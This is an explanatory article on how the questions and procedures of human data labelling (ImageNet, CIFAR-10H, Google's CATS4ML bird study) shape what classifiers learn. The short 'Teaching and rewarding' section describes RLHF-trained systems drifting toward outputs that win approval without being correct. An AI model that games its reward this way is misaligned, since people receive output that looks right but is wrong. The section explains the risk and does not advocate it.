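# Human labelling of training data at scale: how the question put to people shapes what a model learns

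## How human answers become training data

Human labelling, or data annotation, is the practice of collecting people's answers to short questions about pieces of data in order to train a machine-learning model. The questions might ask whether a photograph contains a bird, whether a tweet is hateful, or which of two chatbot replies is better. Developers put them to large numbers of people, many of them paid online workers, and store the answers. A training algorithm then adjusts the model in small steps so that its outputs fit the stored answers more closely. Image recognition, abusive-post filtering and chatbot tuning all rely on this method.

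An annotator (or rater, or labeller) is a person who answers the questions. An item is one thing the annotator judges, such as an image or a pair of replies. The annotation instrument is everything put in front of the annotator: the question, the answer options, any definitions, the order of the items and the layout of the screen. Aggregation is the rule that turns several annotators' answers into one, such as a majority vote. An item's label is the final answer stored for it in the dataset.

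Researchers often publish labels without the instructions given to the labellers. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, examined 200 papers that applied machine learning, 45 of which involved new human labels. About half of those 45 gave too little information to tell what instructions the labellers had received, and only seven gave any details of the labellers' training.

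### One photograph, from camera to dataset

Open Images, a Google dataset of about nine million images, began with photographs uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr under a licence that permits reuse. Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Open Images Dataset V4* that the team identified these photographs in November 2015, then removed inappropriate content, near-duplicates and any picture that also appeared elsewhere on the internet. This last filter removed many of the simple, single-object pictures that search engines favour, so the collection leans towards cluttered scenes.

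The dataset has 19,794 possible classes, too many for an annotator to learn or to check against each picture, so software proposed candidates. For the images reserved for testing, an existing classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) scored every class, and the team kept those with a confidence above 0.5. For the training images, the team ran dozens of classifiers and sampled from the whole range of scores so that annotators also saw unlikely suggestions.

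If "bird" comes up as a candidate for the heron picture, an annotator sees the picture with that word and decides whether a bird is present. This is a verification question, in which the annotator confirms or rejects a proposed answer. In the online crowd, seven people answered each question and the majority decided, so four yes votes were enough to make the heron picture a positive example of "bird". Google's own trained annotators worked in threes on difficult classes, such as ginger beer, and alone on easy ones. If nobody is asked about "bird", the dataset records neither a yes nor a no for that picture.

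CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten categories, including "bird". Its makers started with pictures that search engines had returned for particular keywords, paid students to label them using an instruction sheet, and then checked the students' labels themselves, according to *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018).

Collecting labels involves many small design decisions. For one set of labels, the makers of ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, asked workers whether they would describe the object "as a whole" as round, and told them to ignore the background. Three workers judged each image. Every batch of 100 included six images with known answers, and a worker who got more than two of those wrong had to start again. If the three workers disagreed, the team sent the image to a fourth person under stricter checks. Three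 answers per item is also roughly the norm elsewhere, as Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) point out in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course that applies survey research to labelling. Survey researchers divide answering into understanding the question, retrieving relevant information, forming a judgement and choosing a response. People can go wrong at any of these stages, or skip one.

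### Three questions about the same picture

"Is this a bird?" is a question about an animal. The answer does not depend on what anyone thinks, and an ornithologist with a better photograph could settle it. "Does this look like a bird to a hurried stranger?" is about appearance, and the answer can change with the size of the picture and the time people spend on it. "Would people accept this as a bird?" is about whether they would let a suggested answer stand, so it also depends on who or what suggested it and how much trouble it is to object.

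A bat against an evening sky may well look like a bird at a glance, and if the screen already shows the label "bird", many annotators will probably accept it. Annotators will also disagree about a wooden decoy duck, in this case because some will take "bird" to include a carving of one.

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) came close to directly asking hurried strangers what an image shows. They showed CIFAR-10 images, 32 pixels on each side, to 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person sorted 200 images by clicking one of ten words as quickly and accurately as possible, though there was no time limit. The average session took 15 minutes, or about four and a half seconds per image, and paid $1.50. The Open Images procedure, which gives people ready-made suggestions, is closer to asking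 which labels they would accept.

A dataset records the answers that particular people gave to the question on their screen. Its labels are a reliable guide to whether an animal was a bird only as far as those answers are accurate. Labelled data is useful because people answer very accurately in clear cases, such as a heron in full daylight.

### What a classifier learns from the answers

A classifier learns people's answers through a penalty, or loss, on its predictions. For each image, it outputs a number q between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the answer is yes. Training compares q with the stored answer to calculate the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which is −log q if the answer was yes and −log(1−q) if it was no, where log is the natural logarithm. The loss for a confident prediction is close to zero if it matches the answer and large if it does not.

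Now take all the images of one kind, meaning images that the classifier cannot tell apart and to which it must give the same q. Let p be the share of annotators who say yes to images of this kind, and let every single answer count as a training example. A fraction p of the examples then carries the first penalty and a fraction 1−p carries the second, so the expected loss is

L(q) = −[p log q + (1−p) log(1−q)].

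The slope of L is −p/q + (1−p)/(1−q), which is zero only at q = p. Because L curves upwards everywhere between 0 and 1, this value of q minimises the loss. With p = 0.7, for example, the loss is about 0.61 at q = 0.7, 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99.

So the classifier does best by outputting the rate at which people say yes to that kind of picture when asked that question. The formula doesn't include what the animal actually is. If 70% of annotators mistake distant bats for birds, the ideal output for a distant bat is 0.7, and a classifier that output the correct answer, 0, would have an enormous loss. A real classifier only approximates p because its data and flexibility are limited, but training pulls it towards p. The same holds with more than two categories. Peterson and colleagues show that the expected loss is then the cross-entropy between the distribution of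 human answers and the distribution the model predicts.

If the developer stores only the majority's answer, the classifier learns the probability that a majority says yes instead of the share p. For five annotators and p = 0.7, that probability is about 0.84, so the classifier learns to be overconfident. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses this effect in a simplified model of labelling. Training on every answer recovered the annotators' actual rates, while training on majority votes produced overconfidence that grew roughly with the square root of the number of annotators. But when the assumptions about how annotators behave are wrong, the advantage of using every answer can disappear, and majority labels hold up better. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both publish one label per image, although several pieces of human feedback went into each label. Developers can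 instead keep the split as a soft label, such as 70% bird and 30% not.

### When more votes help and when they hurt

The case for asking several people is old. The Marquis de Condorcet set it out in 1785 for juries and assemblies. Suppose that five annotators each have a 70% chance of being right about an image, and that their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake says nothing about whether the next person will make it. The majority is right if three, four or all five are right:

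10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84.

The factors 10 and 5 count the ways of choosing which three or which four annotators are right. Fifteen annotators of the same quality would reach about 95%.

If the question misleads people about an image, perhaps the bat at dusk with the word "bird" beside it, each annotator might have only a 30% chance of being right. The same sum with 0.7 and 0.3 exchanged shows that a majority of five would then be right only 16% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. With fifteen annotators, the figure falls to 5%. The annotators worked alone, but the same feature of the picture or the wording led most of them to the same wrong answer. This is a shared error, a mistake that many annotators make in the same direction, and collecting more answers does not remove it.

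A dataset usually contains both sorts of image. If nine in ten are ordinary and one in ten is misleading, then with the accuracies above, single answers are right 66% of the time and majorities of five 77%. With a very large number of votes, the figure approaches 90%, because practically all the ordinary images get correct labels and practically all the misleading ones get wrong labels. The labels are more accurate overall, but a classifier can learn the consistent mistakes as easily as it learns anything else.

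Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the error in one answer as β + ρ + σ, where β comes from the item, ρ from the annotator's stable habits and σ from the moment, for instance from tiredness. Averaging over many people shrinks σ toward zero if the momentary slips have no common direction, and reduces ρ to whatever habit the annotators share, but it leaves β unchanged. Weighting annotators by skill, as Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010) did with estimates of each person's competence, expertise and bias, mainly addresses ρ.

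Chew and colleagues also looked for these parts in 500 real pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. The item, the annotator and the occasion each accounted for some of the errors, and ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error. The ninefold figure needs care because the researchers used the pattern of annotations to identify which items were ambiguous. They also counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, so a mistake shared by all four annotators would have counted as correct.

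### What agreement measures

Dataset builders rarely have the true answers, so they commonly report how much annotators agree. The raw percentage can be misleadingly high because some agreement happens by chance. If two people each say "bird" at random to 5% of images, they will agree on about 90% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, one of the most common statistics that correct for this, is defined as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement observed between answers to the same item and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same answers were shuffled among the items. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance.

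Here are three invented annotators answering "Is there a bird in this picture?"

| Picture | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Bird in fact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin on a fence | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Duck on a pond | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Heron in reeds | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Bat at dusk | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Dog on a beach | no | no | no | no |
| Aeroplane | no | no | no | no |

The three annotators' answers form three pairs for each picture, or 18 pairs in all. The answers differ in two pairs, both for the heron, so Dₒ = 2/18 ≈ 0.11. Of the 18 individual answers, 11 are yes and 7 are no. Two of these answers drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 11 × 7 / (18 × 17) ≈ 0.50, which is Dₑ. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.11/0.50, or about 0.78.

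The annotators disagreed only about the heron, which lowers alpha even though the majority label is right. The bat is the only picture with a wrong majority label, and every annotator labelled it a bird. If Ben changed his mind about the heron, alpha would rise to a perfect 1 even though the bat's label would still be wrong.

Alpha measures whether different people give the same answers, so it can be high even when they share an error. Chew and colleagues mention that two annotators may agree consistently because they use the same rule of thumb or learned from the same guidelines. If an instruction sheet told everyone to count any winged shape against the sky, alpha would rise and accuracy would fall. Low agreement means that one label cannot represent everyone's answers, but the cause could be carelessness, a vague question or a real difference of opinion.

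### Teaching and rewarding

Developers can use human answers to train a classifier to predict those answers, as with the birds, or to reward a system for producing outputs, such as pictures or chatbot replies, that people rate highly. The rewards usually come from a reward model, which learns to score outputs as people would. A classifier has no influence over which photographs it receives, so if one in a hundred shows a bat that passes for a bird, that confusion affects about one prediction in a hundred. A rewarded system, however, can change what it produces. Suppose it must draw a grey heron, and annotators approve 85% of accurate drawings but 98% of drawings with more striking, wrong plumage. Training for approval moves the system towards the wrong plumage, and it can end up drawing every heron that way, even if such drawings were rare among those that people first judged. This is the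 concern in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard name for training by such rewards. It applies wherever outputs can look right without being right, because those outputs earn the reward without meeting its aim. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier findings that optimisation can amplify the imperfections of a learned reward signal.

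## Google's experiment on whether people agree that an image shows a bird

The Open Images collection also supplied the pictures for a test of whether people agree about labels as simple as "bird". In early 2021, researchers at Google ran an online contest called CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning). Contestants looked through images labelled by software and submitted those they thought it had labelled wrongly. Ten people entered more than 14,000 image-label pairs, and 10,668 remained after the organisers removed duplicates and invalid entries. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) report in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* how paid annotators judged the remaining pairs.

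The contest used 23 labels, including objects ("canoe"), professions ("nurse") and events ("funeral"). "Bird" drew the most entries, 2,781. The contestants were looking for machine errors, so the collection is full of odd pictures. People would probably disagree much less about ordinary photographs.

### Two ways of asking

In the first round, 19 annotators judged each pair of image and label: seven in the United States, seven in India and five in Canada. They looked at one image at a time and decided whether the label applied. For "bird", the buttons read "Bird", "Not Bird" and "Unable to tell", according to *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023), an earlier version of the paper. The annotators used a general-purpose labelling system and received no training for this task. They spent an average of 5.6 seconds on each pair and could not go back to change an answer.

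In the second round, 14 new annotators per pair, half of them American and half Indian, checked a machine's answer. They received a link to the image, the label and the machine's "yes" or "no", and answered the question "Did the machine correctly predict the label?" Anyone who said no also had to pick a reason for the mistake from a list, such as an artistic depiction or a similar shape. This round covered only the 8,326 pairs on which the first annotators had disagreed strongly or at least one of six Google image classifiers had contradicted the human majority.

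To compare the rounds, the researchers converted the second round's answers into the form used in the first. For example, if an annotator said the machine's answer of "no bird" was wrong, that counted as a vote for "bird". They classed a pair as a clear yes if at least 66% of annotators thought the label applied, a clear no if at least 66% thought it did not, and ambiguous otherwise.

### Drawings, mascots and a roast chicken

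Across both rounds, 4,300 pairs (40.3%) were a clear yes, 2,264 (21.2%) a clear no and 4,104 (38.5%) ambiguous. Of the "bird" pairs, 1,305 were a clear yes, only 43 were a clear no, and 1,433, slightly more than half, were ambiguous. Only 16% of the "athlete" pairs were ambiguous, although "athlete" sounds like the vaguer word. This comparison depends on the images as well as the words, because contestants could submit any images they liked for each label.

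Annotators disagreed about pictures such as a painting of a bird, a sports team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken. They had to decide whether the word "bird" covers a painted bird or a cooked one, and the annotation instrument did not define the word. Sharper images or better knowledge of species would not have helped.

The ambiguous category also contains pictures that lack the information needed to answer the question. For 2,039 pairs, about a fifth of the total, "unable to tell" was the most common answer in the first round. One picture showed a meal that might have been a Thanksgiving dinner, and another showed people in white coats who might have been physicians. Both questions have true answers, but a written definition wouldn't help people find them in the picture, whereas it would settle whether a roast chicken counts as a bird.

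Annotators from different countries disagreed about some pictures. Parrish and colleagues print two such drawings, one showing a bird's skeleton. For one drawing, 67% of the Americans accepted the label "bird", 60% of the Canadians rejected it and every Indian annotator was unsure. For the other, 92% of the Americans accepted the label, while 60% of the Canadians and 86% of the Indians were unsure. The researchers suggest that cultural background influenced the answers. It may have, but all the Canadian answers in the experiment came from the same five people and all the Indian answers in this round came from 13. The researchers recorded nothing about the annotators except their country. Annotators in the same pool might also have picked up the same habit for labelling drawings.

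Krippendorff's alpha for the first round was 0.47, which is moderate at best. It was 0.57 among the Americans, the same among the Indians, and 0.38 among the five Canadians, so differences between countries cannot fully explain the disagreement.

If the human consensus is taken as correct, all six classifiers were wrong on 710 of the 6,564 pairs with a clear human answer. For 55% of those 710, annotators gave a similar shape as the reason, as when a bat resembles a bird.

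### What changed between the questions

This table compares the two rounds for the 8,326 pairs that went through both. The rows give the category from the first round and the columns the category from the second.

| Does the label apply? | Clear yes in machine check | Clear no in machine check | Ambiguous in machine check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear yes | 2,714 | 6 | 464 |
| Clear no | 9 | 845 | 614 |
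| Ambiguous | 1,561 | 325 | 1,787 |

The category changed for 35.8% of the pairs, nearly always to or from "ambiguous". Only 15 pairs moved between clear yes and clear no. The machine check produced more clear yeses, 4,284 compared with 3,184.

The change could be large for a single image. When annotators judged one of the bird pictures directly, 32% accepted the label and 63% could not tell. When they learned that a machine had answered "yes", 93% agreed with it. If "unable to tell" counts as not saying yes, a classifier trained on individual answers should ideally output about 0.32 for pictures like this under the first procedure and 0.93 under the second.

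Parrish and colleagues conclude that small changes in how a task is framed can affect the answers. They also tried to measure how much the task mattered compared with the label and the annotator's country. They first predicted each answer from the annotator's identity alone, then looked at what could explain the remaining error. Task type explained 7.9% of the variance in that error beyond what the other factors explained, label 5.7% and country 1.0%. Together, the three explained about 16%. They measured error as log loss, which has no direction, so the result for task type indicates that answers were easier to predict in one round than in the other, but not whether the machine check pushed people towards yes or no.

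The ranking of task above label depends on the method, because another analysis in the same paper ranks label first. This analysis is a regression in which every annotator and every image-label pair has its own baseline. The researchers compared versions of it by AIC, a score for how well a model fits after a penalty for complexity. Adding the label improved the score by about 7,600 points, adding the task type by 42 and adding the country by 35. Nobody worked in both rounds, so the annotators' individual baselines could account for much of any difference between the rounds.

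### Was it the wording?

The wording of the question was one of many things that changed between the rounds. The second round used different annotators, none of them Canadian, and gave them written guidelines. They could revise their answers, and rejecting the machine's answer took extra work. Any of these changes could have altered the results, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Some of the 35.8% is also plain chance. Suppose that exactly 70% of all possible annotators would say yes to a certain picture, whichever question they get, and that the rest would say no. A random group of 19 reaches the 66% threshold with probability 0.67, and a random group of 14 with probability 0.58. The two groups would put the picture in different categories

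0.67 × 0.42 + 0.33 × 0.58 ≈ 0.47

of the time. Pictures far from the threshold would rarely switch, so the average over all pictures must be lower, but nobody knows by how much. A second group answering the original question would have shown how many categories change when the question stays the same, and the study had no such group.

The choice of pairs may also partly explain why 1,886 pairs went from ambiguous to clear and only 1,078 went the other way. The researchers picked many of the pairs because the first annotators had disagreed. Some of that disagreement was due to chance in who answered, so a new group would be expected to agree more.

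Alpha fell from 0.47 in the first round to 0.20 in the second, and here too the selection of pairs matters. The second round left out 22% of the pairs, mostly easy ones. If the first annotators had agreed perfectly on all of those, and the disagreement expected by chance had stayed the same, dropping them would have cut alpha to about 0.33 without anyone changing an answer, which is roughly half of the fall. The rest could come from the new task, the new annotators or both.

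The experiment gives good evidence that clear majorities are stable, since almost none reversed despite all these changes. It gives much weaker evidence that the wording itself altered the answers.

### Agreeing with the machine

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to an answer already seen. If it affected the second round, people's answers should have moved towards the machine's. Parrish and colleagues print six randomly chosen examples, one for each kind of change between categories, and the percentages moved that way in all six. In one example, 74% of annotators had rejected the label "canoe", but 71% accepted it once the machine had answered "yes". The paper's text says that annotators went against the machine on the bird picture above, but its printed figures show 93% agreeing with the machine.

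The paper also includes examples of people's answers moving away from the machine's. Two bird pictures were ambiguous in the first round and became a clear yes in the second, although the machine had answered "no". The researchers chose those pictures to illustrate machine errors, so they aren't a fair sample either. An overall count of moves towards and away from the machine's answer would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't give one.

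A later experiment isolated one part of the procedure, the extra work of rejecting an answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 American online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked "Is this correct?" The researchers, not an AI, had written the suggestions, so they knew which were wrong and why. Everyone checked the same ten tables, and the analysis used the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

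The researchers randomly chose half of the workers to type in the right value whenever they called a figure incorrect, while the other half only had to click. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, so they missed more wrong ones. But they also rejected fewer correct figures by mistake, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). The effect was small, but because the workers were assigned at random, it is reasonable to attribute it to the extra work. Google's second round had a similar imbalance, because only people who disagreed with the machine had to choose a reason.

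Attitudes to AI had a clearer influence. About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey on AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures, even after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Neither a bonus for the most accurate workers nor starting with three right or three wrong suggestions made a meaningful difference.

Whether people caught a mistake depended mostly on what kind it was. They spotted 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counts. In one table, the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of accounting for electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it. More votes would not have helped there, because most people made the same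 mistake.

This experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot measure anchoring itself. It does show that a checking procedure can make "correct" the easier answer. Agreement between annotators, the usual quality check, may miss this problem. Beck and colleagues warn that it can overstate accuracy when the annotators have all seen the same suggestion.

### Keeping the split

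Soft labels preserve this kind of disagreement. Peterson and colleagues made them for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, using 511,400 judgements by online workers, or about 51 per image. They paid the workers less than $4,000 in total. The resulting dataset is called CIFAR-10H.

The project began with a collection of images of birds and planes that people had sorted to train machines, according to *To See Like a Human*, a Princeton University article by Taylor Beck (2021). The psychologists who came across the collection wanted a classifier that would make the same mistakes as a person, such as taking a blurry deer for a horse.

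The team trained eight neural network designs on the same images, once with the soft labels and once with a single correct category for each image. They tested both versions on other CIFAR-10 images and on sets increasingly different from the training images. The hardest set included animals outside the original categories, such as zebras, which counted as horses.

Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the hardest set. The networks' probabilities improved more than their accuracy did. Cross-entropy, the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, fell from 0.7 to 0.5 on the ordinary images and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the hardest set. The networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

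Any method that discourages overconfidence might have had this effect, so the researchers also compared several other kinds of soft label. One used the average confusion for each category, so that every cat picture had the same small chance of being a dog. Another, mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels. Models trained on labels specific to each image best matched human answers on new pictures. Their advantage in predicting the correct category was less consistent, and for one of the eight designs the category averages did as well as anything else. Drawing a new label from the human answers each time an image came up worked about as well as using the percentages themselves.

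The team also altered images slightly to mislead the networks. When the attack was simple, soft labels improved accuracy for five of the eight network designs. They gave little protection against a stronger attack, which reduced accuracy to 0% with ordinary labels and 1% with soft ones.

Collecting 51 answers for every image would be expensive for a dataset of millions. Peterson and colleagues found that most of the uncertainty lay in about 30% of their images, so a developer could ask many people about those and few about the rest. Google's bird pictures also illustrate a limit of soft labels, which don't record why people disagreed. Workers had to choose one of ten words and could not say that they were unsure. A classifier therefore learns the same thing from a label of 50% bird whether the picture is too blurry to make out or everyone can see a roast chicken and half of them would not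 call it a bird.

### Which one is the odd one out?

Another way to learn more from people is to ask how things relate. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well with the others, which also shows which two they find most alike. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most of the vision models Google DeepMind tested picked the cat, because they relied more on features such as background colour and texture.

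A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position on a map with many dimensions. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used odd-one-out answers to rearrange that map. They measured the similarity S of two images by multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the results. For images i, j and k, the model's probability that i and j are the most alike is

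P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

Suppose the similarity is 2 for fox and cat, 1 for fox and starfish, and 0 for cat and starfish. The model then picks the starfish as the odd one out with probability 0.67, the cat with 0.24 and the fox with 0.09. Training moves the images to bring these probabilities closer to the probabilities with which people pick each one.

The human answers came from an existing dataset called THINGS, in which 12,340 people had given 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements. It covers only 1,854 images, too few to retrain a large model directly without the model forgetting much of what it had learned. The researchers therefore worked in stages:

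1. They left a strong existing model unchanged and trained a small adjustment on top of it to match the human judgements. They used estimated probabilities for the three possible answers, so that the model also learned how sure people were. Its agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%. Because people disagree among themselves, the best achievable score was about 67%.
2. They used this "teacher" model to answer 10 million new odd-one-out questions about ImageNet pictures.
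3. They trained several other vision models on the teacher's answers.

For testing, the team collected new judgements from 473 people, with five people answering each question. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time, which rose to 66% to 69% after training. An individual person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time, so the trained models predicted the majority answer better than a typical person did. They were also less certain about the questions that people took longer to answer.

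Before training, one model placed lizards near some plants and fruits that shared their colours or textures, but afterwards it placed them near other animals. The rearranged maps were also useful for other tasks. When the models had to learn new categories from a single example of each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests. Accuracy also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that models tend to get wrong.

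These gains came from 10 million answers generated by the teacher model, so any mistake it made about human judgement could have passed to the other models. Most odd-one-out questions also have no correct answer. Shown a bat, a sparrow and a mouse, many people might put the bat with the sparrow because both fly, while a zoologist would put it with the mouse because both are mammals. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is flawed and contradictory, and that matching it perfectly may not always be desirable.

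## ImageNet: asking people to confirm a label already chosen

The makers of ImageNet built a far larger dataset in a similar way, years before Google's annotators checked a machine's "yes" or "no". Each photograph's proposed label came from the image search that found it, and online workers confirmed or rejected that label. A picture that turned up in a search for "whippet" therefore either entered the dataset as a whippet or stayed out.

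Much of ImageNet's fame comes from a yearly competition in recognising 1,000 of its categories. In 2011, the leading programs failed on about 25% of the pictures, even with five guesses at each. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet cut the failure rate to 16%. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) calls this a significant breakthrough for the time.

### From a dictionary to 14 million photographs

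The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into about 80,000 sets of synonyms. It defines each set and arranges them all in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a working dog and a working dog is a dog. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, describe how they found pictures for a category:

1. They entered its synonyms into several image search engines. To get more results, they added words from the parent category, as in "whippet dog", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 pictures per category on average, although only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.
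2. They showed batches of these pictures to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, along with the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia. The workers marked the pictures that contained the object, even if something partly hid it or other things surrounded it.
3. They kept the pictures that a convincing majority of workers had accepted.

The size of that majority depended on the category. At least ten workers first judged each picture in a small sample. From their votes, the team estimated how likely a picture was to be a good example after any given set of answers. These are some of the estimates for two categories:

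| Votes so far | "Cat" | "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Workers then voted on each remaining picture until its score reached a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, for example, two yes votes would be enough for a cat, but three would not be enough for a Burmese cat.

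The rule sensibly requires more votes where workers disagree more. But the paper mentions no source of correct labels for the sample apart from the workers' votes, so a shared error, such as taking any sleek brown cat for a Burmese, would raise the estimated confidence.

By 2009 the team had collected 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. Separate checkers reviewed a sample of categories and found 99.7% of the images correctly labelled. Labelling ran from July 2008 to April 2010 and involved about 49,000 workers in 167 countries. The version released in 2011 had about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories. Most research uses only the competition's 1,000 categories, and the standard test for a new model is the competition's validation set of 50,000 images.

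### One label and no alternatives

Workers only had to confirm or reject one proposed label for a picture, and they did not know what the other categories were. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, call this "a somewhat leading question", because people tend to say yes if the picture shows something similar. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and someone who sees a terrier beside the name of one breed has little reason to suspect that the dataset also contains another breed that looks almost the same.

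As with other shared errors, more votes do not help when workers mistake one breed for a similar one. Suppose that 60% of the results of a search for "Staffordshire bull terrier" are correct, 30% show American Staffordshire terriers and 10% show something unrelated. A worker accepts 90% of the correct pictures, 80% of the American Staffordshire terriers and 2% of the rest. This removes nearly all the unrelated pictures, but 31% of the accepted pictures still show the wrong breed. If three workers vote and the majority decides, the figure is 32%.

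Tsipras and colleagues relabelled 10,000 validation images, ten from each category. For each image, they collected about 14 possible labels, made up of the recorded one and the top predictions of ten models. Workers judged each label separately, as in the original procedure. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the recorded one. Even when a picture showed a single object, they often accepted many labels, sometimes up to ten.

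New workers then saw the most popular labels for an image side by side, and chose one label for each object and one for the main object. They picked far fewer labels than earlier workers had accepted when judging labels one at a time. The new workers were no more expert than the earlier ones, so much of the earlier confusion came from the question. Their choice of main object matched the recorded label for only about 80% of the images.

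More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from several ImageNet categories. In 650 of those, most workers chose a main object other than the recorded one. Models nevertheless predicted the recorded label for such images much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. For example, in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, people tend to name the military uniform as the main object, but models predict "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models have learned a pattern in the dataset, where pictures found by searching for the helmet usually include a uniform, but pictures found by searching for uniforms rarely include the helmet.

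When two labels are both true of a picture, workers were right to accept the one they saw. The recorded label also depends on which search found the picture, and a model can gain accuracy by learning to guess which search that was. For some pairs of categories, models can't guess even this. "Laptop" and "notebook computer", for instance, came with the same Wikipedia link, and on the most confusing pairs no model did much better than chance.

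### How many strangers would accept it

An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who accept it as an example of its category. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues introduced the term in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), when they rebuilt the validation set to see whether models would do as well on new pictures. They collected Flickr photographs uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals. Mechanical Turk workers viewed the photographs in grids of 48 and selected those that belonged to the category, with at least ten workers seeing each image. The grids also contained some original ImageNet pictures, which the workers selected 71% of the time on average.

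The researchers then chose ten new pictures per category so that their selection frequencies matched those of the originals. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%.

An obvious suspicion was that years of competition had tuned the models to the old test. In that case, the newest models should have gained little on the new pictures, but the ranking of models barely changed and the better ones lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. They also made two other test sets from the same candidates, using different rules:

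| How they chose the new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Any with at least 70% acceptance | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most accepted per category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels. So even among correctly labelled pictures of the same things, accuracy varied by 14 points depending on how readily people confirmed their labels. Accuracy varied by about as much between the neural networks in the study that were newer than AlexNet.

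Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the matching itself had made the new test harder. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of what share of people would accept a picture. A picture may score well partly by luck, and this is more likely if it comes from a pool of mostly poor pictures.

Suppose that there are easy pictures, which 90% of all possible workers would accept, and hard ones, which 50% would accept. ImageNet's pictures have already passed a vote, so let 80% of them be easy, compared with 30% of the new candidates. Now take only pictures that exactly eight out of ten workers accepted. An easy picture gets this score with probability 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.194, and a hard one with probability 45 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.044. The share of easy pictures among those with this score is then

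ImageNet: 0.8 × 0.194 / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.044) ≈ 0.95

New candidates: 0.3 × 0.194 / (0.3 × 0.194 + 0.7 × 0.044) ≈ 0.65.

The workers' scores for the two groups match, but the new pictures are harder. A model that correctly labels 85% of easy pictures and 55% of hard ones would score 83% on the ImageNet group and 75% on the new one, without being any worse at recognising either sort of picture. If forty workers had judged each picture and 32 had accepted it, more than 99% of both groups would be easy. This error is random, so it shrinks as more people answer, unlike an error the workers share.

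Engstrom and colleagues derive the same effect for selection frequencies that vary smoothly. In their simplified model, if pictures are matched using n answers each, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new test set has the intended selection frequencies and the rest resembles the unfiltered candidates. Here α and β describe how selection frequency varies among the candidates. If both are 2, the share is 71% with ten answers per picture and 91% with forty.

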